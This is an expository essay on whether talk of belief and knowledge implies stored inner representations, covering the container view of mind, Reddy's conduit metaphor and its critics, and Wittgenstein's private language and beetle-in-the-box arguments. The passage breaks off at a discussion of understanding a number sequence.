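# The conduit metaphor and the container view of mind: whether talk of beliefs and knowledge requires inner representations

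## What the container view of mind claims

According to the container view of mind, the mind is an inner space that holds beliefs and knowledge as separate stored items. English speakers often talk as if this were true, though few would defend it in those words. They say "she has it in her head", "he stored the fact away", "it slipped my mind" and "only she knows what is in there". The linguist Michael Reddy studied the related habit of speaking as though we put thoughts into words and sent them to other people. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who talks this way is committed to the existence of such items or is only using a convenient figure of speech.

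The everyday sentences run together at least four claims:

- location: a belief is somewhere inside the believer ("she has it in her head");
- separateness: each belief is a distinct item, so that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest ("he stored the fact away");
- storage: the item stays in place between uses and helps to cause behaviour when it comes out;
- access: the owner can inspect the contents directly, while other people have to work from what she says and does.

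An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) shows how natural the picture is. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and doesn't think about it for several days. Then Kai watches a video about molluscs with a ten-year-old daughter, remembers the fact, and tells her. It seems plausible to say that the fact was in Kai's memory all along and that Kai's belief caused the remark. According to the encyclopedia, most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this account.

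### Plato and Locke

The picture is at least as old as Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates tries to explain how anyone can hold a false opinion. He asks Theaetetus to suppose that each soul contains a block of wax. We hold the wax under our perceptions and thoughts, which leave imprints in it as a signet ring does, and we know a thing for as long as its imprint lasts. We make a mistake when, for example, we see a man in the distance and match the sight to the wrong imprint.

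This does not explain how someone can add seven and five and get eleven, because the mistake doesn't involve perception. Socrates therefore compares the mind to an aviary, in which the birds are pieces of knowledge. The cage is empty in childhood, and learning something means shutting a new bird in it. A man possesses every bird in his cage, but he has a bird only when he catches it and holds it in his hand. Someone who answers eleven has reached for twelve and caught eleven instead. Socrates soon finds fault with this explanation, because it implies that the knowledge a man is holding causes his mistake.

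John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), wrote that the senses "furnish the yet empty cabinet" of the mind, and he called memory the storehouse of our ideas. But he also held that ideas are only actual perceptions, which cease to exist when nobody is perceiving them. The ideas in our memories are therefore "actually nowhere", and to say that we have laid them up means only that the mind has a power to revive them. Locke described ideas as stored while denying that they were, so a writer's choice of words is weak evidence of what the writer thinks is inside a mind.

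### Basic terms

Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, take something to be the case. Someone who reaches for her coffee without looking believes that the mug is on the desk, even if she isn't thinking about it. Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, the mental states we report with a "that" clause. One farmer hopes that it will rain, a second fears that it will and a third believes that it will. They have different attitudes to the same proposition, which is what the sentence "it will rain" expresses.

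On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. If a train leaves at nine, a passenger who read the time in the timetable knows that it does, but one who guessed correctly does not. Edmund Gettier criticised this analysis in 1963, and most later accounts are repairs to it. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is hard to describe as a belief and may be a different matter.

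A disposition is a standing tendency to act or react in certain ways under certain conditions. A glass window is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it.

An inner representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, can be accurate or inaccurate, and helps cause what the system does. Suppose a man walks to his bathroom in the dark. If some state of his brain stands for the layout of the hall, guides his steps, and would be inaccurate if someone moved the bookcase, that state is an inner representation.

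In Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, "criteria" are publicly available grounds that entitle us to apply a word and are part of its meaning. When a child holds her cheek, cries and refuses to chew, these behaviours are criteria for saying that she has toothache. Someone who saw no connection between such behaviour and toothache would not have learned the word "toothache".

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives from other units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which determines how much one unit affects the next. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's prediction of the next piece of text with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. When somebody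 types in a question, the network converts it into numbers and passes them from unit to unit. The numbers that the units compute are called activations, and they differ for each input. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, quote the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's remark that people usually regard a network's weights as encoding its knowledge, which already treats the weights as a container.

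### Accepting some claims without the others

The claim about location is perhaps the easiest to give up. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave it up in 1998, using a story that Toon (2020) retells in *Minds, materials and metaphors*. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They require that Otto always carry the notebook, trust it automatically, and rarely act without consulting it when it might be relevant.

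The argument looks radical, but as Toon points out, it changes only where the belief is. There is still an entry with the right content, and it still sits in storage until Otto needs it. (Private access has gone, of course, since anybody can read a notebook.)

Separateness has better support in common sense. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We find this intelligible. They also imagine Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office: to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. We assume that either reason could have led her to go while the other played no part, and that there is normally a fact about which one did.

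A system can contain information without storing it as separate items. On a map, for example, redrawing a mountain farther north also changes its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis, so neither has to be corrected separately. Some philosophers think human beliefs are structured this way. This would explain why changing one belief so often changes many others without effort, but it makes inconsistent beliefs harder to understand, because one map cannot easily show the mountain in two places.

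A second example is a small neural network that Ramsey and colleagues trained to classify 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for "cats have legs", which was not in its training set. But no part corresponded to "dogs have fur" or to any other single proposition, because each answer depended on many weights, each of which contributed to many answers. When they trained another network on the same propositions plus one more, its weights differed from the original's in many scattered places, and nobody could point to the part that held the added proposition.

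They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs. They did not argue that it does work like this, and they described their networks as tiny toys. The example establishes only that a system can hold information and act on it without having a distinct item for each thing it gets right.

Even those who firmly hold that beliefs are stored items do not claim that every belief is stored separately. Most people believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on without end, and it is hardly plausible that each of these beliefs has its own place in the brain. The usual answer is that a person stores one belief, that there are eight planets, and believes the rest only in the sense that the person can quickly infer them from it.

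Giving up the storage claim is a bigger step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is going on inside him, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists, who take such cases seriously, hold that believing something is having a suitable pattern of dispositions, whatever inner states lie behind it. On this view, the storage claim might be true of human beings, but storage would not be what makes them believers.

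A dispositionalist can still treat some beliefs as private. A Muscovite in 1937 might think that Stalin's purges are wrong and tell no one. Many dispositionalists now include private reactions, such as the disapproval he feels and the words he says silently to himself, in the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. His opinion can therefore be hidden from his neighbours without being an object inside his mind.

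Finally, on the container view, a person may be unable to access a belief that is stored in the mind. The educational psychologist Carl Bereiter wants to replace this view with one in which the mind can act knowledgeably without stored beliefs. In *Our Oldest Unchallenged Folk Theory at Last Faces Its Day of Reckoning*, he allows that the mind's contents seem to come to us directly in experience. But social psychologists speak of implicit beliefs, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict with what a person consciously endorses. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) explain in *Belief* that researchers look for these indirectly, for instance by timing how fast people sort words and faces into categories. If these are stored beliefs, people may not know they have them. Whether such tests measure beliefs, or only associations that people have absorbed from their culture, is still in dispute.

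In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan (2015) argues that introspection does not reach the mechanisms underlying thought. He reports that when he attends to his own spontaneous thinking, he finds loose associations and half-formed ideas with little structure. Someone may know very well what she believes without knowing how, or whether, her brain stores it.

A person can use the word "representation" without accepting all four claims. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downward, so the magnets guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from the oxygen-rich surface, which is toxic to them. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, the magnetic system represents the direction of safer water because its function is to indicate that direction. The representing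 state is inside the organism and helps to cause its movement. But it need not be one of many separate items or last beyond the moment, and the bacterium does not inspect it.

So the word requires location, at least in the sense of being inside the system (which might include Otto's notebook), and the causal half of the storage claim. It does not require separateness or access. Lasting storage is necessary only when a representation has to account for a belief like Kai's, which persists for days without use. The word also implies that the state stands for something and can be wrong about it. Being in a container does not imply this, since a coin in a jar need not be about anything. Dretske did not think that the bacteria had beliefs in the full sense, which he thought required many such systems working together, acquired partly through learning.

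### Meaning, truth and causes

When someone says "Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street", we can ask what the speaker means, what makes the sentence true, and what causes Inga to walk to 53rd Street. These are different questions, but the container view answers all three with a single stored item. On this view, the speaker is referring to the item, its presence makes the sentence true, and it causes Inga to walk there.

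Toon explores a view called fictionalism, on which someone who says that Inga has a belief treats her as if she had an entry in an inner notebook. Similarly, someone can say that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot without thinking that Italy is a boot. A pattern in Inga's behaviour makes the remark about her correct: she heads for 53rd Street and not 52nd, and she gives the same address to anyone who asks. The view leaves it to cognitive science to discover what goes on in her brain while she does so.

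Ramsey and colleagues think that talk of belief is a theory that posits separate inner causes. If the brain turned out to have none, then, in their view, the word "belief" would refer to nothing. Bogdan replies that everyday talk of belief requires only that there be some underlying mechanism, whatever it is. Similarly, a table is solid because of forces between atoms, but a person who calls it solid makes no claim about atoms.

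Alice's trip to the office is a good test of this disagreement. People who say that she went in order to see her assistant mean that this reason moved her and the e-mail did not, so their claim involves causes. But they need not have any opinion about what form the cause takes in her brain. Bogdan's position seems stronger on that point, although a system in which no difference at all corresponded to the two reasons would still be a problem for him.

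Mandelbaum and Ballarini also warn against confusing the word "belief", or even the concept, with the mental state. People once meant something by "witch" even though there were no witches. Similarly, a complete account of what speakers mean by "believes" would leave open whether the word refers to anything real.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini write that in much of the older literature, thermostats and chess computers had beliefs only for those who were dispositionalist enough, or else in a derivative sense. Language models challenge that assumption because they might count as believers on a wider range of theories if their representations are complex enough. Suppose somebody says a language model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its answers to many differently worded questions are evidence about its dispositions, and experiments on its activations are evidence about what causes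 those answers. Which kind of evidence bears on whether the remark is true depends on what it takes to know something, and neither kind can settle that.

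## How English speaks of thoughts as things sent in words

English speakers often describe communication as the movement of thoughts from one head to another. Teachers tell students to get their ideas across, and readers complain that an essay is empty or that they got nothing out of it. Reddy (1993) listed and classified such expressions in *The conduit metaphor* and argued that they mislead the people who use them. The paper, first published in 1979, drew heavily on comments that instructors had written on students' essays.

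Reddy borrowed his approach from Donald Schön, who wrote about education and social policy. Schön held that the stories people tell about a troublesome situation determine which remedies they look for. For example, planners who think of a slum as a disease will want to remove it. Reddy asked what stories English speakers tell when communication goes wrong.

### Packing and unpacking

Most of the expressions belong to what Reddy called the major framework. They imply that:

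- language transfers thoughts bodily from one person to another ("You still haven't given me any idea of what you mean");
- speakers and writers insert their thoughts into words ("Try to pack more thoughts into fewer words");
- words contain the thoughts, or fail to ("Your words are hollow");
- listeners and readers take the thoughts out again ("Can you actually extract coherent ideas from that prose?").

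These fit together like the stages of a delivery, and something can go wrong at each stage. A writer may put in too little meaning, put it in the wrong place or force it into words that do not fit. Readers have less to get wrong, because unpacking seems easy. Reddy's impression was that people who talk this way find it easier to blame the speaker. If a reader finds nothing, the writer must have made the parcel hard to open ("That remark is completely impenetrable"). If a reader finds too much, we say he is "reading things into the poem", as though he had put the thoughts there himself and then pretended to discover them.

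In the minor framework, thoughts move without words to carry them. People release them into a space outside their heads ("Put those thoughts on paper before you lose them!"), where they exist whether or not anyone is thinking them ("That concept has been floating around for decades"). They may then enter somebody else's head or go over it, as delicate emotions do in one of Reddy's examples. Reddy suspected that people accept this version easily because they are dimly aware that words have no insides. This version fits less well with the container view of mind, since a concept that floats around for decades need not be in anyone's mind.

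### What the 70 per cent counts

Reddy reduced his examples to patterns he called core expressions. He used "repertoire member" (RM) for any thought, feeling or meaning, and "signal" (S) for any word, sentence, poem or other pattern of marks or sounds. "Put this concept into words" and "put your anger into a letter" are both instances of the core expression "put RM into S".

Reddy counted about 140 core expressions that belong to the conduit metaphor, and 30 or 40 that are neutral or suggest a different picture. The conduit metaphor's share would then be about 80 per cent, but Reddy admitted that the notion of a core expression was loose and gave a conservative estimate of at least 70 per cent. He also thought the remaining expressions had little influence. Many are abstract words of Latin origin, such as "communicate", which suggest no rival picture, and most combine easily with the conduit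 metaphor. For example, "Communicate your feelings using simpler words" is neutral, but "communicate your feelings in simpler words" describes the feelings as being in the words.

The 70 per cent is a share of the entries on a list and does not measure how often people use them. English has far more regular verbs than irregular ones, for example, yet the irregular verbs "be", "have" and "go" appear in almost every conversation. Nasiadka, in *Is the Conduit Metaphor a Really Wrong Metaphor*, misreads the figure as meaning that the metaphor structures about 70 per cent of everyday speech and writing.

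Semino (2005), in *The metaphorical construction of complex domains*, counted uses in a corpus of 120 samples of late twentieth-century British writing. The samples totalled 258,348 words, divided equally among fiction, newspaper reports, and biography and autobiography. A team at Lancaster University had marked by hand the passages that present speech, writing or thought. Semino examined 2,563 phrases that introduce someone's words, such as "she said", and 985 reports of speech acts, such as "he demanded a helicopter".

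She classed a phrase as metaphorical if it contained a word with a more basic current meaning that was unconnected with talking but could explain the word's use for speech. "Bombard", as in bombarding a guard with questions, qualifies, but "express" does not, because its physical meaning is no longer current. By this standard, 249 of the introducing phrases (about 10 per cent) and 214 of the speech-act reports (about 22 per cent) were metaphorical. Together they make up 13 per cent of the total, and many of them do not describe speech as sending thoughts in words.

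The two percentages are compatible because Reddy and Semino counted different things in different kinds of text. Novels and newspapers mostly report who said what, usually with the verb "say". Reddy's instructors were judging how well students had conveyed their ideas. In *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited*, Grady mentions the linguist Claudia Brugman's objection that such comments are too unusual a sample to support conclusions about the culture at large. Reddy's list is good evidence that English has many conduit expressions for assessing communication, but poor evidence that they dominate ordinary talk about it.

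### The toolmakers

Reddy compared the conduit metaphor with a different account of communication, which he called the toolmakers paradigm. He imagined a huge compound shaped like a wagon wheel, with one person living in each wedge between the spokes. Every wedge has water, trees, plants and rocks, but in different kinds and amounts. A machine at the hub passes sheets of paper from wedge to wedge. The inhabitants cannot visit each other, shout over the walls or exchange samples of anything, so they know about each other only what they can infer from the drawings on those sheets.

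Person A, who lives among trees, invents a wooden rake for clearing dead leaves and sends instructions for making one to B, C and D. A doesn't think to specify wood. B's land is rocky, so B starts making the head from stone, tries it on a wooden handle and finds it very heavy. B decides that the tool must be for digging up small rocks, and that A must be big and strong. Two large prongs would make it lighter and better suited to large rocks, so B ends up with a pickaxe and sends out instructions for it. C, who has a swamp to clear, makes a hoe, and D, who has a lake, makes a gaff for fishing.

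A builds B's pickaxe out of wood, has little use for it and worries that B has misunderstood the rake. They exchange more drawings, but these do not fit together. A is close to giving up. While rubbing two pebbles together in frustration, A thinks of drawing signs for "rock" and "wood". Once B understands the signs, many of their earlier instructions make sense, and each has learned something about where the other lives.

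If the conduit metaphor were accurate, the machine at the hub would be a duplicator. Person A would put the rake in a chamber and press a button, and exact copies would appear in the other wedges. Nobody would have to build or guess anything. The machine might sometimes damage a rake, but the recipient would not mistake it for a hoe and could send it back and wait for another.

The two accounts differ mainly in whether understanding is the normal outcome. With the duplicator, understanding is automatic and only failure needs an explanation, whereas people in the toolmakers' compound misunderstand each other unless they work at it. Reddy compared this to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that order tends to decrease in a system left to itself. The comparison is loose, since the law concerns physical systems, not how often people misunderstand a sentence.

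Reddy added a sequel about the harm a false picture could do. An evil magician hypnotises the toolmakers so that each of them, after building a tool from instructions, forgets the work and remembers receiving the tool ready-made. They stop making an effort and blame the sender for every defect. When A sends out a fine rake and gets back what looks like a grotesque parody of it, A concludes that the others are mad or malicious. The magician represents the English language. Reddy worried that people who think of understanding as unpacking neglect the skill it requires. He extended this worry to libraries, which in his view preserve marks and not ideas.

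### "Poem" and "message"

Reddy also thought that the conduit metaphor had affected the meanings of many nouns. He took the term "semantic pathology" from the linguist Stephen Ullmann, who used it for a word that has acquired incompatible meanings that can fit the same context. For example, someone who says "I'm sorry" to a friend who has missed a train may be sympathising or apologising, and the friend may mistake one for the other.

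The word "poem" has a similar double meaning. In "The poem has five lines and forty words" it refers to a text, but in "Donne's poem is very logical" it refers to the thoughts a reader has on reading the text. "Martha's poem is so sloppy!" could be a complaint about her handwriting or her thinking. Reddy explained the double meaning by metonymy, in which the name of one thing spreads to another that regularly accompanies it. If the thoughts are in the text, the two are always found together and can share a name.

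The ambiguity causes no trouble for people who think texts contain thoughts. But according to the toolmakers paradigm, there is one text and as many assembled poems as readers, which is hard to say in English. The plural "poems" normally means several texts. "Our versions of the poem" suggests either that the texts differ or that there is one correct poem, which each of us has changed to suit our own preferences.

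The double meaning is a pathology only for someone who already accepts the toolmakers paradigm, so it can't be a reason to accept that paradigm. The double meaning may not even come from the idea of containment. The word "newspaper" means the paper in "the newspaper got wet" and the company in "the newspaper sacked its editor", but people don't think of the company as being inside the paper.

Reddy's most ambitious example was information theory, which Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver set out in a book in 1949. In this theory, the sender and the receiver each start with a copy of the same set of alternatives and the same code. Suppose two friends live on opposite sides of a bay. They list eight possible plans for an evening and assign each plan a different pattern of three lamps, each of which can be on or off. One friend chooses a plan and sets the lamps, and the other sees the pattern and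 finds the plan on her copy of the list. Three lamps have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, exactly enough for the eight plans. If the plans are equally likely, the theory measures the choice as three bits of information. The plan itself does not travel across the bay, so the second friend needs her list to identify it from the lamps.

The toolmakers communicate in much the same way. But Shannon and Weaver called the chosen alternatives the "message", a word with the same two meanings as "poem". In "I got your message but had no time to read it", the message is a set of marks, while in "Okay, John, I get the message", it is what John wants the speaker to understand. Shannon and Weaver wrote "message" at the receiving end of their diagram, and Reddy thought they should at least have written "reconstructed message". Weaver also described some messages as heavily loaded with meaning, and said the transmitter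 changes the message into the signal, although a code only pairs the two. Shannon was sometimes more careful, and wrote of the receiver "reconstructing the message from the signal".

Reddy believed that such wording had obscured the theory and caused attempts to apply it to human language and behaviour to fail. His evidence for this is weak. He accepted that the mathematics was unaffected. It is also reasonable to write "message" at both ends of the diagram, because the same sequence of choices occurs at both, as when two pianists in different cities play the same piece. The theory measures how far a signal narrows down a set of alternatives, not what those alternatives mean, and that is reason enough for it to explain little about conversation. Weaver may have been no more confused by his own phrases than Locke, who called memory a storehouse while denying that it stored anything.

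### One metaphor or several

Grady points out that people don't use the rest of the vocabulary of parcels to talk about communication, though they should be able to if they really thought of it as sending parcels. It would be odd to say "I opened your essay and found the contents to be very clear" unless the essay had come in an envelope. Sealing a parcel is a normal part of sending it, but someone who seals her ideas in a poem has made them hard to get at. Couriers, envelopes and freight have no standard role in talk about language. Grady also doubts that posting things is a large enough part of life to have shaped how people think about something as basic as talking.

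People also use much of the supposed parcel vocabulary where nobody is communicating. They say that tree rings contain the story of a region, or that a detective got little information out of a partial shoeprint, though no one put the story or the information there. Grady concludes that the conduit metaphor combines simpler metaphors, each with its own basis in physical experience and each applied to many other subjects.

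| Simpler metaphor | In talk about language | In talk about other things |
|---|---|---|
| The parts of a whole are its contents | She packs ideas into each statement | There are seven days in a week |
| Achieving a purpose is getting an object | I can't get any meaning out of this sentence | I finally landed a good job |
| Becoming accessible is coming out | A closer reading reveals the feelings in a story | Salt brings out the flavour of meat |
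| Transmitting energy is handing something over | Your concepts come across beautifully | He gave me a vicious kick |

*The Conduit Metaphor*, an entry in a list of metaphors compiled at Berkeley, makes a similar correction to one of Reddy's patterns. It classes "The book gave her a good idea" as a metaphor for causing something, because people also say "The pastrami gave her indigestion", and pastrami causes indigestion without containing it or sending it to anyone.

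Grady compares sentences that sound natural with sentences that don't, a method that depends on the linguist's own judgment. Semino reached a similar result from her corpus. Metaphors for speech came most often from transferring objects ("Sir Hugh gave his assessment last Monday"), followed by making objects ("make a comment"). Others came from seeing, moving, fighting and holding things up. None of these sources was specific to speech. An infection can attack the lymphatic system, just as a politician can attack a proposal. Even the transfer metaphors were not all about thoughts. When Sir Hugh gives an assessment, he may be handing over the act of assessing, or the words, rather than a thought that was previously in his head.

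These results weaken the idea that English speakers have a special theory of communication as delivery, but they don't prove that the metaphors are only words. Grady thinks that the simpler metaphors do structure thought, and Semino shows that they can combine into a single physical scene in which speakers approach each other, collide and pass things to each other. Grady also keeps the container view of mind, since his explanation of why people speak of having an idea assumes that minds have contents. He suggests that we can examine and use those contents much as we can our possessions.

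### A defence of the conduit metaphor

The linguist Tomasz Krzeszowski accepted that people use the conduit metaphor but denied that it has the bad consequences critics attribute to it. According to Nasiadka, who reports and extends his argument, Krzeszowski objected that Reddy had considered containers, objects and sending only in the abstract. Sending can mean mailing, throwing or slinging. A container can be a rigid box or a soft carton, and if the carton gives way in transit, the contents may lose their shape and the recipient will have to work to restore them. The metaphor therefore does not imply that the listener is passive.

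The conduit metaphor doesn't imply that meanings are fixed, either. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who developed Reddy's work into a general theory of metaphor, had argued that if words are containers, they must have meanings independent of any context or speaker. Krzeszowski replied that nothing in the metaphor requires the objects to be rigid or unchanging. Nasiadka adds that someone has to collect and open even an undamaged parcel, and that people readily use the metaphor to describe the receiver's effort, as when they complain that a listener isn't trying to "get" their ideas.

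This is a good answer to the claim that the metaphor makes people lazy listeners. If the metaphor fits both lazy and hard-working listeners, it can hardly explain why people listen badly or well. The answer is less effective against the toolmakers paradigm. A person who straightens a squashed rake is repairing what the sender posted, whereas B never receives a rake and has to build one from local materials.

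Eubanks (2001), in *Understanding metaphors for writing*, defends the conduit metaphor on other grounds. He argues that people combine it with the idea that language is power and use it to judge the ethics of what others say and write. Someone who calls a minister's apology hollow is accusing the minister of insincerity, and may have no theory about where meanings are located.

### From talking to thinking

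Lakoff (1993) credits Reddy with showing that "the locus of metaphor is thought, not language". The chief evidence is that conduit expressions form a system. They fit together, and people can produce new ones that others understand at once, which makes them harder to dismiss than unrelated idioms would be. Grady's observations weaken this evidence, since part of the system is missing and much of the rest is used equally to talk about shoeprints and salt.

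Reddy also found the expressions very hard to avoid. When he lectured on them, his students kept asking why he was using them himself. To avoid asking whether they had got anything out of an article, he had to ask whether they had managed to construct something from it, which is not how people talk. But a phrase may be hard to avoid simply because it is the usual one. Astronomers, for example, say that the sun rises, even though they do not calculate its position as if it went round the Earth.

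Reddy thought that English speakers can briefly think of communication without the conduit metaphor, but that the old expressions keep drawing them back to it. To test this, we would need evidence other than the expressions themselves, such as whether teachers who talk of getting ideas across spend less time checking what their students have understood. Reddy offered no such evidence. He did warn that readers might resist the argument because it was true of them, but that would allow him to count disagreement as support.

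Even if people do think this way, it does not follow that what they believe is false. Words have no insides, so the major framework is false if taken literally, but hardly anyone takes it literally. "She got the idea across" is true if and only if her audience understood the idea. The talk of giving is even partly accurate. When one singer teaches another a tune, both have the same tune afterwards, although nothing has left the first singer. Similarly, when a station guard tells a passenger that the train leaves at nine, both then believe the same proposition. Reddy mainly objected to the assumption that sharing ideas takes no effort, and a person can use every expression on his list without assuming that.

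### What Reddy leaves inside the head

Reddy denied that thoughts travel, but he still treated them as things inside people. He wrote that only Mary can perceive Mary's feelings directly, and that ideas are shut up inside each person's skull. He thought listeners use their own mental material to build something like a replica of the speaker's thought. In his story of the toolmakers, this material is the wood and stone in each toolmaker's wedge, and the walls keep everyone else out.

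This account retains all four claims of the container view: thoughts are located inside the thinker, they are separate members of a repertoire, the repertoire stays in place for the thinker to draw on, and only the thinker has direct access to it. Reddy's claim about access is stronger than the one in everyday talk, in which Mary's feelings sometimes come through to other people.

One can therefore reject the conduit metaphor and keep the container view, as Reddy did, or reject both. A dispositionalist can say that the guard's remark changes the passenger's dispositions, so that she will hurry at five to nine, answer "nine" if someone asks, and be surprised if the train leaves at half past eight. Nothing has travelled from the guard's mind to hers, and the description does not mention a replica.

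The replicas also create a difficulty for Reddy. A and B are delighted when their drawings finally fit together, but neither has seen the other's rake or ever will. Only the reader can look into both wedges and compare the tools. People talking about a real rake can fetch one and point to it, but the rake in the story stands for a thought, and on Reddy's account nobody can compare two people's thoughts directly. If the two rakes had been quite different but the drawings had still fit, A and B would have passed every test of understanding available to them. It is then hard to say what the hidden rakes add to the explanation. Wittgenstein raised a similar doubt about private objects.

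## Wittgenstein on private objects and inner states

On Reddy's account, each person's thoughts are inside that person's skull, where no one else can perceive them. In *Philosophical Investigations*, the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) asked how a word could get its meaning from something only one person can perceive. The book consists of numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined opponent, and philosophers still disagree about what the best-known ones prove.

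Two arguments in the book bear on the container view of mind. The conclusion of the first, about sensations, is that a thing only one person could know about cannot give a word its meaning. The conclusion of the second, about understanding, knowing and believing, is that we do not use these words to report inner processes. A reader can accept either and reject the other.

### The diary

The words of a private language, in Wittgenstein's sense, would refer to sensations that only the speaker could know about, so nobody else could understand the language even in principle. A girl's diary written in cipher doesn't qualify, because it is disguised English and her brother might crack the code.

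Our ordinary words for sensations are tied to outward expressions such as crying. Wittgenstein suggests that a child learns the word "pain" when he hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use in place of crying. To imagine a private language, we have to imagine a sensation that has no such outward expression.

In section 258 he imagines keeping a diary about a sensation of this kind. He writes "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. The argument then runs as follows:

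1. The diarist cannot put the definition of "S" into words, because other people could then understand it.
2. He therefore has to define "S" by concentrating on the sensation as he writes the sign, as if he were pointing to it inwardly.
3. A definition has to settle how to use the sign afterwards. If the inward pointing works, he will remember the connection between sign and sensation correctly in future.
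4. "Correctly" means something only if using the sign correctly differs from merely seeming to.
5. Nothing in the story supplies this difference. On each later occasion the diarist has only his impression that this is S again.
6. The inward pointing has therefore not given "S" a meaning.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* considers two answers the diarist might give when we ask what he means by "S" on Thursday. The first is that he means whatever he is feeling now. But then Thursday's entry cannot be false, because the same feeling determines both what "S" means and whether the entry is true. He is like the man in another of Wittgenstein's remarks who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it.

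He might instead say that he means the kind of sensation he named on Monday. This assumes that he picked out a kind on Monday, which is the point in doubt. Concentrating on Monday's example does not settle whether a stronger sensation, or one in a different place, would count as S. He is not even entitled to the word "sensation", since it belongs to the language he shares with other people.

Wittgenstein then imagines the diarist discovering that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has gone up. The sign now has a use, because he can tell without the instrument that his blood pressure is rising. But it no longer matters whether he recognises the sensation correctly, since his predictions would be just as good if he misidentified it every time. "S" has acquired a meaning that anyone can learn, perhaps "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises".

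### The beetle in the box

In section 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, or a thing that keeps changing, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, that use would be the same whatever the boxes contained, so the contents cannot give the word its meaning.

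The beetle example illustrates a theory of how we talk about sensations, in which "pain" is a label that each of us attaches to a private object. The boxes stand for minds and the beetles for sensations. Wittgenstein concludes that if we think of the word this way, the object "drops out of consideration as irrelevant". Pain is obviously relevant to talk about pain, so we should give up the theory.

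Wittgenstein does not conclude that the boxes are empty. When his opponent complains that he has turned the sensation into nothing, he replies that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He accepts that groaning in pain differs from groaning without it, and asks what difference could be greater. He concludes only that something about which nobody could say anything would contribute no more to a word's meaning than nothing would.

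Wittgenstein's beetle is useless because it has no effect on anything outside its box. If beetles scratched at the lids, or if their owners had to buy food for them, other people could begin to find out what was in the boxes. An inner representation is more like one of these beetles, since it helps to cause what its owner does. Reddy could say the same of his hidden rakes, because the shape of A's rake affects what A draws. But he would then have to give up the idea that nobody except A could learn anything about it.

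### Is the diary argument about memory?

Many readers have taken the argument to be that the diarist might misremember which sensation he called "S", with no way of checking. That version is easy to answer, because the same doubt would make ordinary languages impossible too. Everyone's memory is fallible, including the memories we use to check others.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that the diarist has to remember what "S" means, which is different from never applying it to the wrong sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and argues that the problem begins on the first day. If the diarist established no use for the sign on Monday, he has nothing to remember, well or badly, on Thursday. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

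A related objection is that the argument depends on verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means nothing unless someone could check it. The phrase "no criterion of correctness" does sound verificationist. The reply is again that the diarist's problem comes before any checking, because nobody has said what would make an entry of "S" right. We do know what would make a claim about the number of leaves on a tree in 1400 right, so we can understand the claim even though nobody will ever check it.

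This reply is good but leaves open what makes anyone's use of a word right. Saul Kripke raised this question in 1982 using the word "plus". A woman has done only a limited number of sums, so her answers also fit some other rule that gives the same results as addition for those sums but different results for others. Kripke argued that no fact about her shows which rule she meant. In his view, we say that she means addition because she passes her community's tests, and a private speaker has no community to set such tests. But Wittgenstein dismissed the paradox Kripke relied on as a misunderstanding, so this may be Kripke's argument rather than Wittgenstein's.

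Critics also mention languages that are private only by accident. Someone who grew up alone on an island, for example, might invent signs for its plants that nobody else would understand. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, holds that such languages strengthen the case against the diary argument. The usual answer is that the islander, unlike the diarist, has something to be wrong about. The plants exist whatever he thinks about them, so he can call a fern by the wrong sign and discover his mistake when he eats it.

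The argument is still disputed. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, distinguishes three versions and thinks they all fail. The case against inward pointing seems strong to the extent that a single act of attention does not settle how to go on using a word, but something else about a solitary mind might settle it.

### What happens when someone understands

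The second line of argument begins with a sequence of numbers. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule, and suddenly B says, "Now I can go on!" Wittgenstein asks what happened at that moment. B may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1 for the nth term. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Or he may have thought "That's easy!" and carried on writing.

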